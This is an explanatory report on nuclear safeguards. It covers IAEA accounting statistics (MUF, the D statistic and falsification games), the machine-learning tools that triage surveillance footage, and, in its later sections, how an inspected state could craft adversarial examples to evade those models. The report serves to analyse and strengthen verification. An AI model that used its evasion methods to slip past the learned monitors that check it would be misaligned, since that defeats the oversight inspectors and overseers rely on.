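# Could an inspected state deceive machine-learning tools used in nuclear safeguards?

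## How nuclear safeguards work and where learned models are used

Nuclear safeguards are the measures international inspectors use to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them worldwide, and in the European Union a second inspectorate, Euratom, works alongside it. A state accepts inspection by signing a safeguards agreement. In June 2025, 191 states had one in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a yearly report to its member states.

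In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals, took just under 1,000 samples, kept almost 1,400 surveillance cameras in service and obtained over 2,800 commercial satellite images. These totals were given in a video at the opening of the Agency's November 2026 symposium, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA counted more than 3,000 field verifications in 2024, so the number is not rising, even though the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards are. The IAEA's Department of Safeguards lists a growing workload and budget constraints among its difficulties in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which sets out the help the Agency wants from outside.

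Inspectors now use learned models to help sort footage and documents. A learned model is software that derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Inspectors differ from most users of such models because the inspected state may want the software to fail. The state also runs or oversees the facility, supplies much of the data and can read the published research on the models.

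### One inspection cycle

Safeguards at a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder start with paperwork. (Japan is building such a plant, J-MOX, and expects to finish its main building in March 2028.) The operator keeps an account of every batch, and the national authority turns those accounts into declarations, the formal reports in which a state tells the IAEA about its nuclear material, facilities and activities. For such a plant, the declarations cover the building's design, every shipment in or out, and the stock on hand. By June 2025, 144 states had also accepted an additional protocol, which requires them to declare more and let inspectors into more places.

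About once a year the operator halts production, cleans out the equipment and measures everything in the plant. Inspectors then compare two numbers. The first is what the books say should be present: the opening stock, plus receipts, minus shipments. The second is what the operator measured. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

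MUF is almost never zero in a plant like this. Powder clings to pipes and filters, and every scale and detector has some error, so inspectors need statistical tests to tell an ordinary discrepancy from a loss.

The IAEA judges the size of a loss against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA routinely writes an evaluation of the material balance for every plant that handles loose material (powder, liquid or gas) and has more than one significant quantity in stock or passing through. It also sets goals for how quickly it should detect diversion, the removal of declared material from its declared peaceful use. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave this goal as one month for one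 significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

Inspectors check the operator's measurements by visiting the facility, counting the containers and independently measuring a random selection. For many items, they record the radiation that comes through the container wall, a method called non-destructive assay. From others, they take a small amount of material for chemical analysis, which is slower and more expensive but more exact. They send these samples to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria or to a wider network of qualified laboratories in member states. Inspectors also take environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared material or activities.

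Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact and the camera above it recorded no movement, the last measurement still holds and nobody has to repeat it. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. They can check newer seals on the spot, whereas older ones had to be sent back to headquarters. At some storage sites, a laser curtain detects intrusion across a whole area, so inspectors don't have to seal each cask separately. The IAEA had such systems at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024.

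Authentication gives assurance that data come unaltered from a known instrument, but it does not show that what the instrument recorded was genuine, so an authenticated camera can still record a staged scene. Who supplies the equipment and software also matters for deception. National and regional safeguards authorities provide some of the cameras for equipment that they use jointly with the IAEA, and they help develop software for reviewing the data, as the IAEA acknowledges in its list of the support it received.

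Surveillance review is the examination of recorded footage for activity that matters to safeguards. According to the report of the IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* of January 2020, its purposes are to confirm that the recorded activity matches the declarations and to find any sign that material has left its proper place. Most of the footage shows a room where nothing happens. The report describes the job as important, tedious and labour-intensive, which explains why surveillance became the first big use of machine learning in safeguards.

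In the last stage of the cycle, the IAEA evaluates the state as a whole. A group of its staff, the state evaluation group, lists the routes by which the country could obtain material for a weapon. The country might divert material from a declared plant, misuse a declared plant, or build a secret one. The group estimates how long each route would take and sorts the routes into three bands: two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. The IAEA checks short routes and those with more sensitive material more often and more intensively, so inspectors would visit the imaginary plutonium plant often.

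The group then compares the declarations with field results and other information, such as trade records, open publications and commercial satellite images. Satellite images matter most where inspectors cannot go. In February 2026 Iran told the Agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under the conditions it faced. Four days later, as the IAEA (2026) reported to its board, the Agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Such images can lead the Agency to ask questions or request a visit, but it cannot use them to measure what is inside the tunnel.

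### Classifiers, anomaly detectors and thresholds

Two kinds of learned model are common in this field. A classifier learns from labelled examples to put each input into a category, such as "a fuel cask is in the picture" or "no cask". An anomaly detector learns from routine data what is normal and gives a high score to whatever departs from it. Anomaly detectors are appealing for safeguards because there is almost no footage of real diversion to learn from. However, a plant changes over time, and new but innocent behaviour can look as strange as a violation. Saimir Baci, who had worked on self-driving cars, raised this difficulty at the IAEA workshop in 2020.

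Both kinds of model give each event a score, and a person reviews the events that score above a chosen threshold. A false alarm is a flagged event that does not matter to safeguards, and a miss is an event that does matter but is not flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 recorded events, of which 10 matter to safeguards.

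| Threshold | Relevant events flagged | Misses | False alarms | Events for a person to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 0 | 190 | 200 |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 31 | 40 |
| High | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

At the high threshold, the reviewer's workload falls by 99%, but the reviewer never sees three of the ten relevant events. The reduction in workload does not measure missed events, so the two figures need to be reported separately.

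The miss rate is also harder to measure, because relevant events are rare. Suppose a model catches all ten relevant events in a test. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would catch all ten about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, an inspectorate would need to test the model on about 300 relevant events and find no misses. The calculation also assumes that future events resemble the test events, and a state that wants to hide something has strong reason to make them different.

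### Tools that inspectors use now

The IAEA reviews its surveillance footage with a program called Next Generation Surveillance Review. The program synchronizes footage from several cameras so that a reviewer can follow an object from one area to another, and it has better motion detection than the program it replaced, according to *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)*. Motion detection alone can detect a change in the picture, but it can't tell whether the cause is a fuel cask or a worker with a ladder.

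Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, can search surveillance images for the cask itself. The IAEA focused its development work on casks carrying spent fuel from the cooling pond to dry storage at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design whose frequent fuel movements make review especially burdensome. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning analysis of surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and had validated it for one in Japan. It reports that the analysis saves inspectors substantial time but gives no figure. The IAEA monitors well over a thousand facilities, so the method was in operational use at only a small fraction of them at that date.

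The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has built a tool called Next Generation Model Trainer, with which inspectors train their own models. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. No ready-made model recognises the objects that matter in nuclear plants, those objects vary greatly between facilities, and labelling images takes time. The tool therefore trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest within its view. In each model, a large vision network, already trained on other images, converts the picture into a compact numerical description. A small classifier then learns from the inspector's labels to sort those descriptions into relevant and irrelevant.

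Two techniques reduce the time an inspector spends labelling images. In active learning, the software first shows the inspector the images whose labels would improve the model most. In label propagation, it extends a label from one image to others that resemble it. An inspector can therefore produce a model quickly from limited data, but testing and validating it then takes a long time.

In one comparison, the number of events for focused manual review over six months fell from 700 to 11, a 98% cut, according to the Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026). Euratom inspectors, who review footage from across the EU in Luxembourg, are now rolling out the tool. The IAEA also plans to add it to its own review program as a second method of detecting objects, alongside its existing one.

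The Joint Research Centre also describes the tool as "still spotting everything that matters" and as completely reliable, which are much stronger claims than the figure supports. The announcement doesn't give a miss rate or say how many of the 700 original events were relevant. If about ten were, the tool could have caught them all over the six months and still have a miss rate of one in four, by the arithmetic above. Longer validation at several sites may well justify more confidence, but ordinary validation would still test the tool only during normal plant operation, not when an operator was trying to evade it.

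Outside surveillance, the IAEA uses simpler tools. Its chatbot, which mainly helps with administrative work, is built on a large language model that runs on the agency's own premises without an internet connection. Other software reads paper copies of declarations to reduce typing, and machine learning helps gather and rank open-source information for analysts. Errors in reading declarations or ranking publications could do more harm than a chatbot error on a travel form, because an analyst might never see the correct version or the right document.

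### Research prototypes

Much of the published research concerns systems that inspectors do not yet rely on. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, developed an anomaly detector for surveillance video that learns only from normal behaviour, so its developers did not need to anticipate every possible violation. Shoman (2024), in *AI/ML Applications for Nuclear Material and Control at SNL*, reports that Sandia passed the algorithm to the IAEA, but this does not mean that inspectors routinely use it.

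The same laboratory has studied whether models could monitor the sensors in a processing plant and reduce the need for expensive chemical analysis. It found that they could, but good results required a particular calibration of the sensors and a particular experimental set-up. Shoman also reports that measurement error limits how small a loss a model can detect if it has learned from normal data alone. In a study of reactors whose fuel circulates as pebbles, machine learning performed well, but the laboratory noted on a slide that it "might not be necessary", because the anomalies that the researchers expected were easy to detect without it.

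Sandia's Inspecta is a digital assistant for inspectors in the field. The prototype recognises speech and reads printed numbers. Its developers began with examining seals, a repetitive job in which a person can easily misread a digit.

Newer work uses multimodal foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that handle both pictures and text. A reviewer can search the footage for an object by typing a description of it, without first training a classifier. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) tried such a toolkit on images from a training exercise. They ran the object detection overnight and showed the results to the participants on the last day. The participants liked the text search, which is evidence that reviewers would want such a tool but little evidence of how often it misses something.

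The public record is less clear about satellite images. Nuclear Engineering International reported from the IAEA's symposium on AI and nuclear energy that Director General Rafael Grossi had named satellite images and surveillance footage as fields where AI already helps. But experts who met at the Agency in January 2025 advised it to develop internal benchmarks for satellite image analysis, to measure how models perform under safeguards conditions. If the Agency had a mature system in daily use, it would presumably have those benchmarks already. In January 2026 it still listed advanced analytics, including machine learning, among the 17 capabilities for which it most needed outside support.

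### The rule on human control

The January 2025 meeting also produced the clearest public statement of the limits the Agency sets on AI. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* says that AI already helps to prioritise open-source information and review footage, but that it "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". It also says that people must keep control of the process, the findings and the conclusions. The document is a non-binding workshop summary, though the Department of Safeguards said that it would inform the Department's internal policies. A year later the Department announced SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI and deploy it under "policies, procedures and governance".

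AI was on the agenda again at the symposium of 9–12 November 2026, as a topic for discussion rather than decision. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* listed the deployment of AI under innovation and the oversight of AI tools over their working life under resilience. It also listed AI among the disruptive technologies that could undermine safeguards. According to Xinhua, Massimo Aparo, the head of the Department, singled out progress at the opening in designing plants with safeguards in mind, in training national authorities and in inspectors' equipment.

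A rule about conclusions applies at the end of the process, but a video model is used near the beginning for triage, which means deciding which items a person will look at. An inspector who reviews 11 events selected by the model can reject its judgement on any of them, but cannot correct for events the model missed, because those are never shown.

Inspectorates care about detection probability, the chance that a given violation raises an alarm. Invented numbers can illustrate how triage affects it. Suppose a reviewer who watches all the footage gets tired and notices 90% of the events that matter. With triage, a model flags 95% of those events, and a fresher reviewer with only a few clips to judge recognises 99% of the ones it flags. Triage then catches 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, of the events. So triage can beat full human review, and may often do so in a plant where nobody is cheating.

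If a state finds a way to make the model flag only 20% of one kind of event, detection of that event drops to about 20%, even though the reviewer is as good as before. Under full human review, the same trick would fail unless it also fooled the reviewer.

More cautiously, the inspectorate can have a person watch everything and use the model as a second check. An event then goes unnoticed only if both miss it, but the inspectorate loses nearly all the time saving that was its reason for buying the model. The phrase "focused manual review" leaves it unclear where Euratom's practice falls between these two arrangements. Its inspectors may skim the other 689 events or never open them.

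## How inspectors check numbers that the operator may have falsified

Safeguards statisticians planned for dishonest operators decades before anyone trained a model on surveillance footage. They had little choice, because the operator produces nearly all the data under the rules that states negotiated in 1970 and 1971. Inspectors remeasure part of it. If their figures agree with the operator's within measurement error, they accept all of the operator's figures and use them to close the material balance.

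In *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975) described two ways an operator could divert nuclear material. It can report truthfully and hope that the loss will pass for measurement error, which is known as diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Or it can falsify the records so that the books still balance. It can also combine the two, covering up part of the loss and leaving the rest in MUF. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic argued that the inspectorate has to assume the operator will choose whichever mix is hardest to detect. They called the chance of detecting that mix the guaranteed probability of detection, since any other choice would be at least as easy to detect.

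### Testing MUF against its measurement error

Each of the four terms in MUF carries measurement error. If those errors are independent, their variances add up:

σ² = σ²(opening stock) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(shipments) + σ²(closing stock)

Here σ is the standard error of MUF, roughly how far MUF strays from zero when nothing is missing. Inspectors set a threshold of z standard errors and investigate if MUF exceeds it. If M kilograms are missing and the operator has reported truthfully, then

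detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed error falls below x standard deviations. A z of 1.64 gives a false alarm in 5% of honest balances, and a z of 2.33 gives one in 1%. The IAEA's safeguards glossary mentions 1% as a typical setting, because inspectors have to investigate every false alarm.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic studied a plant near Buffalo, New York, that separated plutonium from spent fuel, and put the standard error of its MUF at 4.1 kilograms of plutonium over six months. If one significant quantity (8 kilograms) went missing, the formula gives a 62% chance of an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate and a 35% chance at a 1% rate. Better measurements would raise both chances.

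Even those odds depend on truthful records. Suppose a small plant should have 110 kilograms according to its books, but the operator has removed 8. An honest measurement of the closing stock would find 102 kilograms, and MUF would be 8. If the operator instead reports a closing stock of 110, MUF is zero. Inspectors can't detect the false figure by examining the balance alone, because the arithmetic is correct.

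### Remeasuring a random sample

Inspectors catch false inputs with the random selection of items that they measure themselves. They use the differences in that sample to estimate the difference across the whole stock. If a class contains N similar items and they remeasure n of them, the D statistic for that class is

D = (N/n) × the sum of (operator's value − inspector's value) over the n items

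Suppose inspectors remeasure 25 of 200 containers, and the operator's values for those 25 add up to 1 kilogram more than the inspectors' values. D is then 8 kilograms. For a plant with several classes of material, inspectors add up the values of D for each class.

Inspectors also compare the two values for each item separately and investigate any difference that is too large, usually more than about three standard deviations. Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023), in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*, report that the IAEA's sampling plans currently assume these item-by-item tests. They studied what would happen if inspectors also applied D to each class, because D is better at detecting small biases.

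The 200 containers make a useful example. Let each hold 0.4 kilograms of plutonium, so that an operator has to empty 20 of them to collect 8 kilograms. It reports all 20 as full. The inspectors remeasure 25 containers, and for now assume that they recognise an empty one whenever they measure it. They fail only if all 25 come from the 180 honest containers:

chance of picking at least one falsified item = 1 − C(180,25)/C(200,25) ≈ 94%

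where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They get this result by checking one container in eight.

An operator that needed only five falsified containers would escape about half the time, but it would have to take 1.6 kilograms from each, and they hold 0.4. This is why the statistical manual that the IAEA (1982) published for its inspectors starts from the content of an item. It assumes that a diverter falsifies as few items as possible by taking everything in each, and gives the approximate sample size as

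n = N × (1 − β^(1/r))

Here r is the number of items the diverter must falsify, and β is the highest chance of missing them all that the inspectorate will accept. The IAEA's glossary lists three common levels of verification, with target detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. For the 200 containers, the formula gives samples of 3, 7 and 22. A single defect counts as detection. The manual does not prescribe what inspectors do next, but they might, for example, check the whole class or calculate how much the defect changes MUF.

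### Falsifications smaller than the measurement error

The 94% is the chance of selecting a falsified item. The glossary distinguishes this from the chance of recognizing that the item is falsified, which depends on the instrument. A completely emptied container is easy to notice, but it is harder to notice when an operator removes a little from each container and reports the original amount.

The table below varies the size of the falsification and keeps the 20 falsified containers and the sample of 25. Its figures apply if the inspectors investigate when the operator's value exceeds theirs by more than three standard deviations of the normal difference between them, and if errors on different items are independent.

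| Falsification per item, in standard deviations | Chance that measuring a falsified item raises an alarm | Chance that at least one falsified item raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 84% | 90% |
| Much larger | 100% | 94% |

The sample is the same size in every row, but the amount inspectors can learn from it varies, so the quality of the instrument matters as much as the number of items sampled. At a fuel plant in Hanau, Germany, around 1980, a radiation measurement of uranium metal had a random error of 5%, or about 180 grams of uranium-235 on an average item. Chemical analysis reduced the error to 0.1%, or less than 4 grams.

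Burr, Krieger, Norman and Zhao (2016) calculated a case with larger errors. With 20 of 200 items falsified and 30 remeasured, item-by-item tests and the D statistic each had a 17% chance of detection. With 40 items falsified, the chance fell to 6% for item-by-item tests and 14% for the D statistic. Falsifying more items made detection less likely because their formula divides a fixed total among the falsified items, so each falsification is smaller and harder to distinguish from the noise.

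But skimming yields little from each item, so the operator has to falsify many items to collect a useful amount, and D adds the small differences together. In the extreme case, the operator overstates all 200 containers by one standard deviation each. Testing the 25 sampled items one at a time then gives a 44% chance of at least one alarm. D would be five times its standard error, so with a threshold of three standard errors the chance of an alarm is 98%.

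That last figure holds only if the errors are random, so that they average out over the sample. If the inspectors calibrate their instrument badly, every reading is off in the same direction, and remeasuring more items doesn't reduce the error. If such shared errors make up a quarter of the variance of each difference, the chance that D raises an alarm falls from 98% to about 13%. An inspectorate in that position needs better calibration or a different method more than a larger sample.

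Under the 1982 manual, inspectors plan for falsifications of several sizes at once. A quick check, such as tipping a container to feel its weight, is enough to find an item that is missing most of its content. Inspectors use precise measurements of individual items to find moderate falsifications that the quick check would miss, and they use D to find small biases across many items. Both methods use the same precise measurements, so inspectors calculate the sample size needed for each and take the larger.

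### The falsifier's best strategy

*Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) models inspection as a zero-sum game in which the inspector tries to maximize the probability of detection and the operator tries to minimize it. It applies the model to the Hanau plant, which made highly enriched uranium fuel. The inspector has a fixed number of working hours and decides how many items to remeasure in each class. The operator wants to divert a fixed amount of material and decides which records to falsify and by how much. Solving the game gives the inspector the plan that guarantees the highest detection probability whatever the operator does. If the operator falsifies every item in a class by the same amount, the inspector should measure more items in large classes and in classes with large random errors, and fewer in classes where each measurement takes a lot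 of time.

The operator's best way to falsify its numbers depends on how much material it wants to divert. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres (1983), in *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances*, compared falsifying every item in a class by a small amount with falsifying only some items by a larger amount. The first strategy is better for the operator when the diversion is small, and the second is better when it is large, although the operator must then hope that the inspector doesn't select the falsified items. The better strategy changes at the point where the detection probability is 50%.

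The strategies switch at that point because they give D the same average, equal to the amount falsified, but different amounts of variation. If the operator falsifies only some items, D varies more because it also depends on how many of them the inspector happens to draw. When the diversion is too small to push D over the threshold on average, this extra variation hurts the operator by occasionally pushing D over. When the diversion is large enough to raise an alarm on average, the extra variation gives the operator the best chance of avoiding one.

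An inspectorate that ignores the extra variation will overestimate how likely its plan is to detect falsification. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic (1987)* warned that detection probabilities can be "far too optimistic" if analysts use standard errors that apply only to unfalsified data. For example, suppose falsification gives D a mean of five times its standard error for unfalsified data, and the threshold is three times that standard error. The usual calculation gives a 98% chance of detection. If selective falsification doubles the standard error, the correct figure is 84%.

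The guarantee also covers only the strategies that the analysts included. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres wrote that their two models "do by no means exhaust all falsification possibilities". Shipments and receipts are harder to analyse than a store of containers, because an item may have left the plant before the next one exists. The inspector has to decide whether to check each item as it passes, and the operator can wait until then to decide whether to falsify it. In 1980 Avenhaus and his co-authors knew of no satisfactory theory for shipments and receipts at a plant that handles several classes of material.

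### Combining MUF and D

Inspectors need both statistics because MUF detects a loss that the operator leaves visible in its records, and D detects one that it hides by falsifying them. Avenhaus and colleagues found that against the best possible test, an operator should hide the whole loss so that none of it appears in MUF. They warned that this does not make the MUF test unnecessary. If inspectors dropped it, the operator would stop falsifying its records and take the material openly, and D would raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had been taken.

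Inspectors can test MUF and D separately and investigate if either test gives an alarm. Each test then needs a higher alarm threshold, so that the two don't raise too many false alarms between them. Inspectors can instead subtract D from MUF and test the result. In the plant with 8 kilograms missing, if the operator reports truthfully, MUF is 8 and D is about zero, so MUF − D is about 8. If the operator overstates the closing stock by 8 kilograms, MUF is zero. D is then about −8, because closing stock is subtracted in the balance, so MUF − D is still about 8. The IAEA's manual describes MUF − D as the inspector's own estimate of the plant's MUF.

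Subtracting D also largely removes the operator's measurement errors, since they appear in both numbers. An operator could also exaggerate its own systematic error to make inspectors accept a larger MUF as normal. Inspectors would find that claim hard to refute, but it makes no difference when they use MUF − D.

The inspectors' own error remains, and it can be large. Avenhaus and colleagues gave an example of a 5-kilogram diversion in which the standard error was 2.9 kilograms for MUF and 7.3 kilograms for D. By their formula, a test of MUF − D with a 5% false alarm rate has only a 19% chance of detecting the diversion. That chance rises to 56% if the standard error of D falls to 4 kilograms. They also showed that when D is very noisy, separate tests of MUF and D detect some diversions more often than a test of MUF − D does. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic had pointed out in 1975 that separate tests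 also let inspectors see at once whether the problem lies in the operator's measurements or in the balance.

*The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion* (Goldman and Beedgen, 1982) compares separate tests with a third method, a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the data fit the most plausible combination of diversion and falsification than they fit the assumption that neither occurred. In one example, the operator's figures show 1 kilogram of material unaccounted for (MUF) and the inspector's figures show 3, each with a standard error of 1. Neither of the separate tests raises an alarm, but the likelihood-ratio test does. That seems right, because the inspector's own balance is three standard errors from zero.

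Their calculated probabilities of detecting a 3-kilogram diversion show when the method helps. All the calculations assume a 5% false alarm rate and a standard error of 1 kilogram for the operator's balance.

| Inspector's error compared with operator's | 1 kg covered up: separate tests | 1 kg covered up: likelihood ratio | All 3 kg covered up: separate tests | All 3 kg covered up: likelihood ratio |
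|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 53% | 94% | 62% | 85% |
| Twice as large | 47% | 68% | 33% | 33% |
| Four times as large | 39% | 53% | 16% | 13% |

The better test makes a big difference when measurements are good. But when the inspector's measurements are four times less precise than the operator's and the operator has covered up the whole diversion, both methods miss more than four diversions in five. No analysis of the same data can make up for a poor independent measurement, and this presumably applies to machine-learning models of plant data too.

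### Why the rule can be public

The IAEA has published its sampling formula, its definitions of a defect and its test statistics. A state can use them to work out its best strategy, but the guaranteed detection probability already assumes that it has done so. In the example of the 200 containers, even if the operator knows that the inspectors will remeasure 25, which instrument they will use and what difference will make them suspicious, emptying 20 containers still leaves a 94% chance that they will pick at least one of those. If the operator knew which 25 they would pick, it could empty only containers outside the sample, and the chance would be zero. The inspectors therefore have to keep the draw secret until the operator can no longer change its records or its containers. Secrecy is unnecessary after that, because they make a new draw for the next inspection.

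Publishing the rule may even help the inspectorate. *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* argues that an announced procedure can deter violations. Open rules also had a political reason behind them. Avenhaus wrote in *Material Accountability* (1977) that more than 40 states could agree on international control because accounting for material was "objective" and did not rest on inspectors' impressions. A state would probably be less willing to accept an accusation based on a formula it was not allowed to see.

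Inspectors also randomise the timing of their visits. The standard safeguards agreement allows them to make some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA combines short-notice random inspections with what it calls mailbox declarations, in which the operator submits its operating data almost as they arise, before it knows whether an inspection will follow. The operator therefore can't wait for inspectors to announce a visit and then adjust its records.

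Random sampling has limits that a larger sample cannot remove. Two plants could pass the same material between them so that inspectors count it twice, even though every container they measure is genuine. To counter this, the IAEA inspects both plants at the same time or arrives at short notice. Random sampling also covers only the items on the operator's list, so it cannot reveal a secret store. If inspectors remeasure only some properties of the material, the equipment that measures the others must be secure. In their example of the plant near Buffalo, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic had inspectors check only the concentration of plutonium, assuming that the equipment for weighing and measuring volume was tamperproof. If it was not, their detection probabilities were too high.

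The classical tests also depend partly on data that the state supplies. To set a threshold, analysts estimate how much operator and inspector measurements normally differ, using pairs of measurements from earlier inspections. Burr and his co-authors found that four pairs were too few for a good estimate and that 50 gave a much better one. But analysts need only a handful of error estimates, and they can check the inspectors' share of the error by measuring reference materials of known content.

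A learned model usually has far more adjustable numbers than the older methods, and after training it normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. If a state found an input that the model misjudges, it could reuse that input and expect the same mistake, because there would be no new random draw. A fair comparison with the older methods would therefore require the model's chance of detection when the state already knows how the check works. Inspectors can calculate that chance for the 200 containers.

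## Adversarial examples and what a state would need to know to make them

Inspectors have no figure like the 94% for the 200 containers when they use a learned model, because a state can search for inputs that the model misjudges. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a learned model give a wrong answer. Using one against a finished model is called evasion. Poisoning is a separate problem, in which the adversary corrupts the data the model learns from.

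### The smallest change that flips the answer

Suppose a model sorts surveillance images into "relevant" and "irrelevant". An image x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and f(x) is the category the model assigns to it. The adversary wants the smallest change δ that alters the category:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, often as the largest change to any single pixel. In practice, researchers usually set a limit on this size instead, such as 8 or 16 steps on a brightness scale of 255, and look for any change within it that makes the answer wrong. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the adversary wants a particular one.

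An adversarial change to an image must leave the correct answer the same. If someone removes the cask from the picture, a model that finds no cask is right. The budget, which is the limit on the size of the change, serves as a proxy for this condition because a small enough change can't turn a cask into an empty floor.

Researchers report a model's robust accuracy, the share of test images it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. They cannot try every change, so they run the strongest attacks they know and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where the known ones failed.

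### A linear model with 10,000 inputs

The simplest kind of model is enough to show why tiny changes can work. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Say that the model calls an image relevant if its score is above zero. It has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and each weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. An adversary who knows the weights shifts every input by 0.02, which is about five steps of brightness. It darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones, so each shift lowers the score by 0.0002. Together they lower it by

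0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2

An image that scored 1 now scores −1. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic formula, the estimated probability that the image is relevant falls from 73% to 27%.

Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only 0.02, a hundred times less, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A model can therefore handle flickering lights and grainy pictures well but still fail against someone who chooses the direction of every change. The attacker benefits from the same arithmetic that inspectors rely on when they use the D statistic to detect skimming.

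Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the shift per input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the shift in the example would move the score by only 0.02. They also tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

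For a linear model, the smallest change needed per input is exactly the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. If that sum is about 100, an image that scores 1 needs a shift of just over 0.01 per input. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also requires that the change leave the correct answer the same. Under that condition, an adversarial example must exist if the input is closer to the model's boundary between categories than to the true boundary. If the two boundaries meet at a large angle, an adversarial example can exist even when the model's boundary is farther away.

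The adversary in this example can adjust every pixel separately, which is a strong assumption. Suppose it controls only 500 of the 10,000. The same shift per pixel then moves the score by 0.1. To move it by 2, the adversary would have to shift each of those pixels by 0.4, two-fifths of the way from black to white, which somebody looking at the picture would probably notice.

### Why deep networks share the weakness

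Deep networks are not linear, so the example doesn't fully explain why they fail too, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear to have the same weakness. Designers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear pieces because such networks are easier to train. Changing an input by a single step, in a direction calculated from a linear approximation of the network, was enough to mislead many of them.

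*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption with a method that finds exactly where a network's output stops being linear along a line between two inputs. The original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, and the output changed slope more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Linearity still explains how small changes add up, but it can't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks.

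A second explanation is that adversarial examples arise from the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the right category but can be reversed by a small change, and that a model trained only to be accurate will use them. To test this, they altered images so that a model put them in the wrong category, labelled them with that category, and trained new models on the result. The new models still classified ordinary images correctly much of the time, so the alterations must have carried useful information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) replies that these patterns lose most of their usefulness when a model learns by a different method, and that adversarial examples made under one method hardly transfer to models trained under another.

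Other researchers have studied whether geometry helps explain adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that adversarial examples get easier to construct as the number of inputs grows, across many networks and image sizes. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks. Salvatore and his colleagues measured the set of all images that a network confidently puts in one category. For small images of 3,072 numbers, that set had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same thing. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the space around it passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions were harder to mislead,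 but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the photographs did.

The most recent account attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts therefore overlap, and a change that affects one also affects others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed in small artificial models that more overlap generally made attacks easier, and that training a model to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether such training reduced overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a model with enough dimensions to keep every category separate and failed to find an adversarial example in 1,000 attempts. They conclude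 that overlap is sufficient to cause the vulnerability but may not be necessary.

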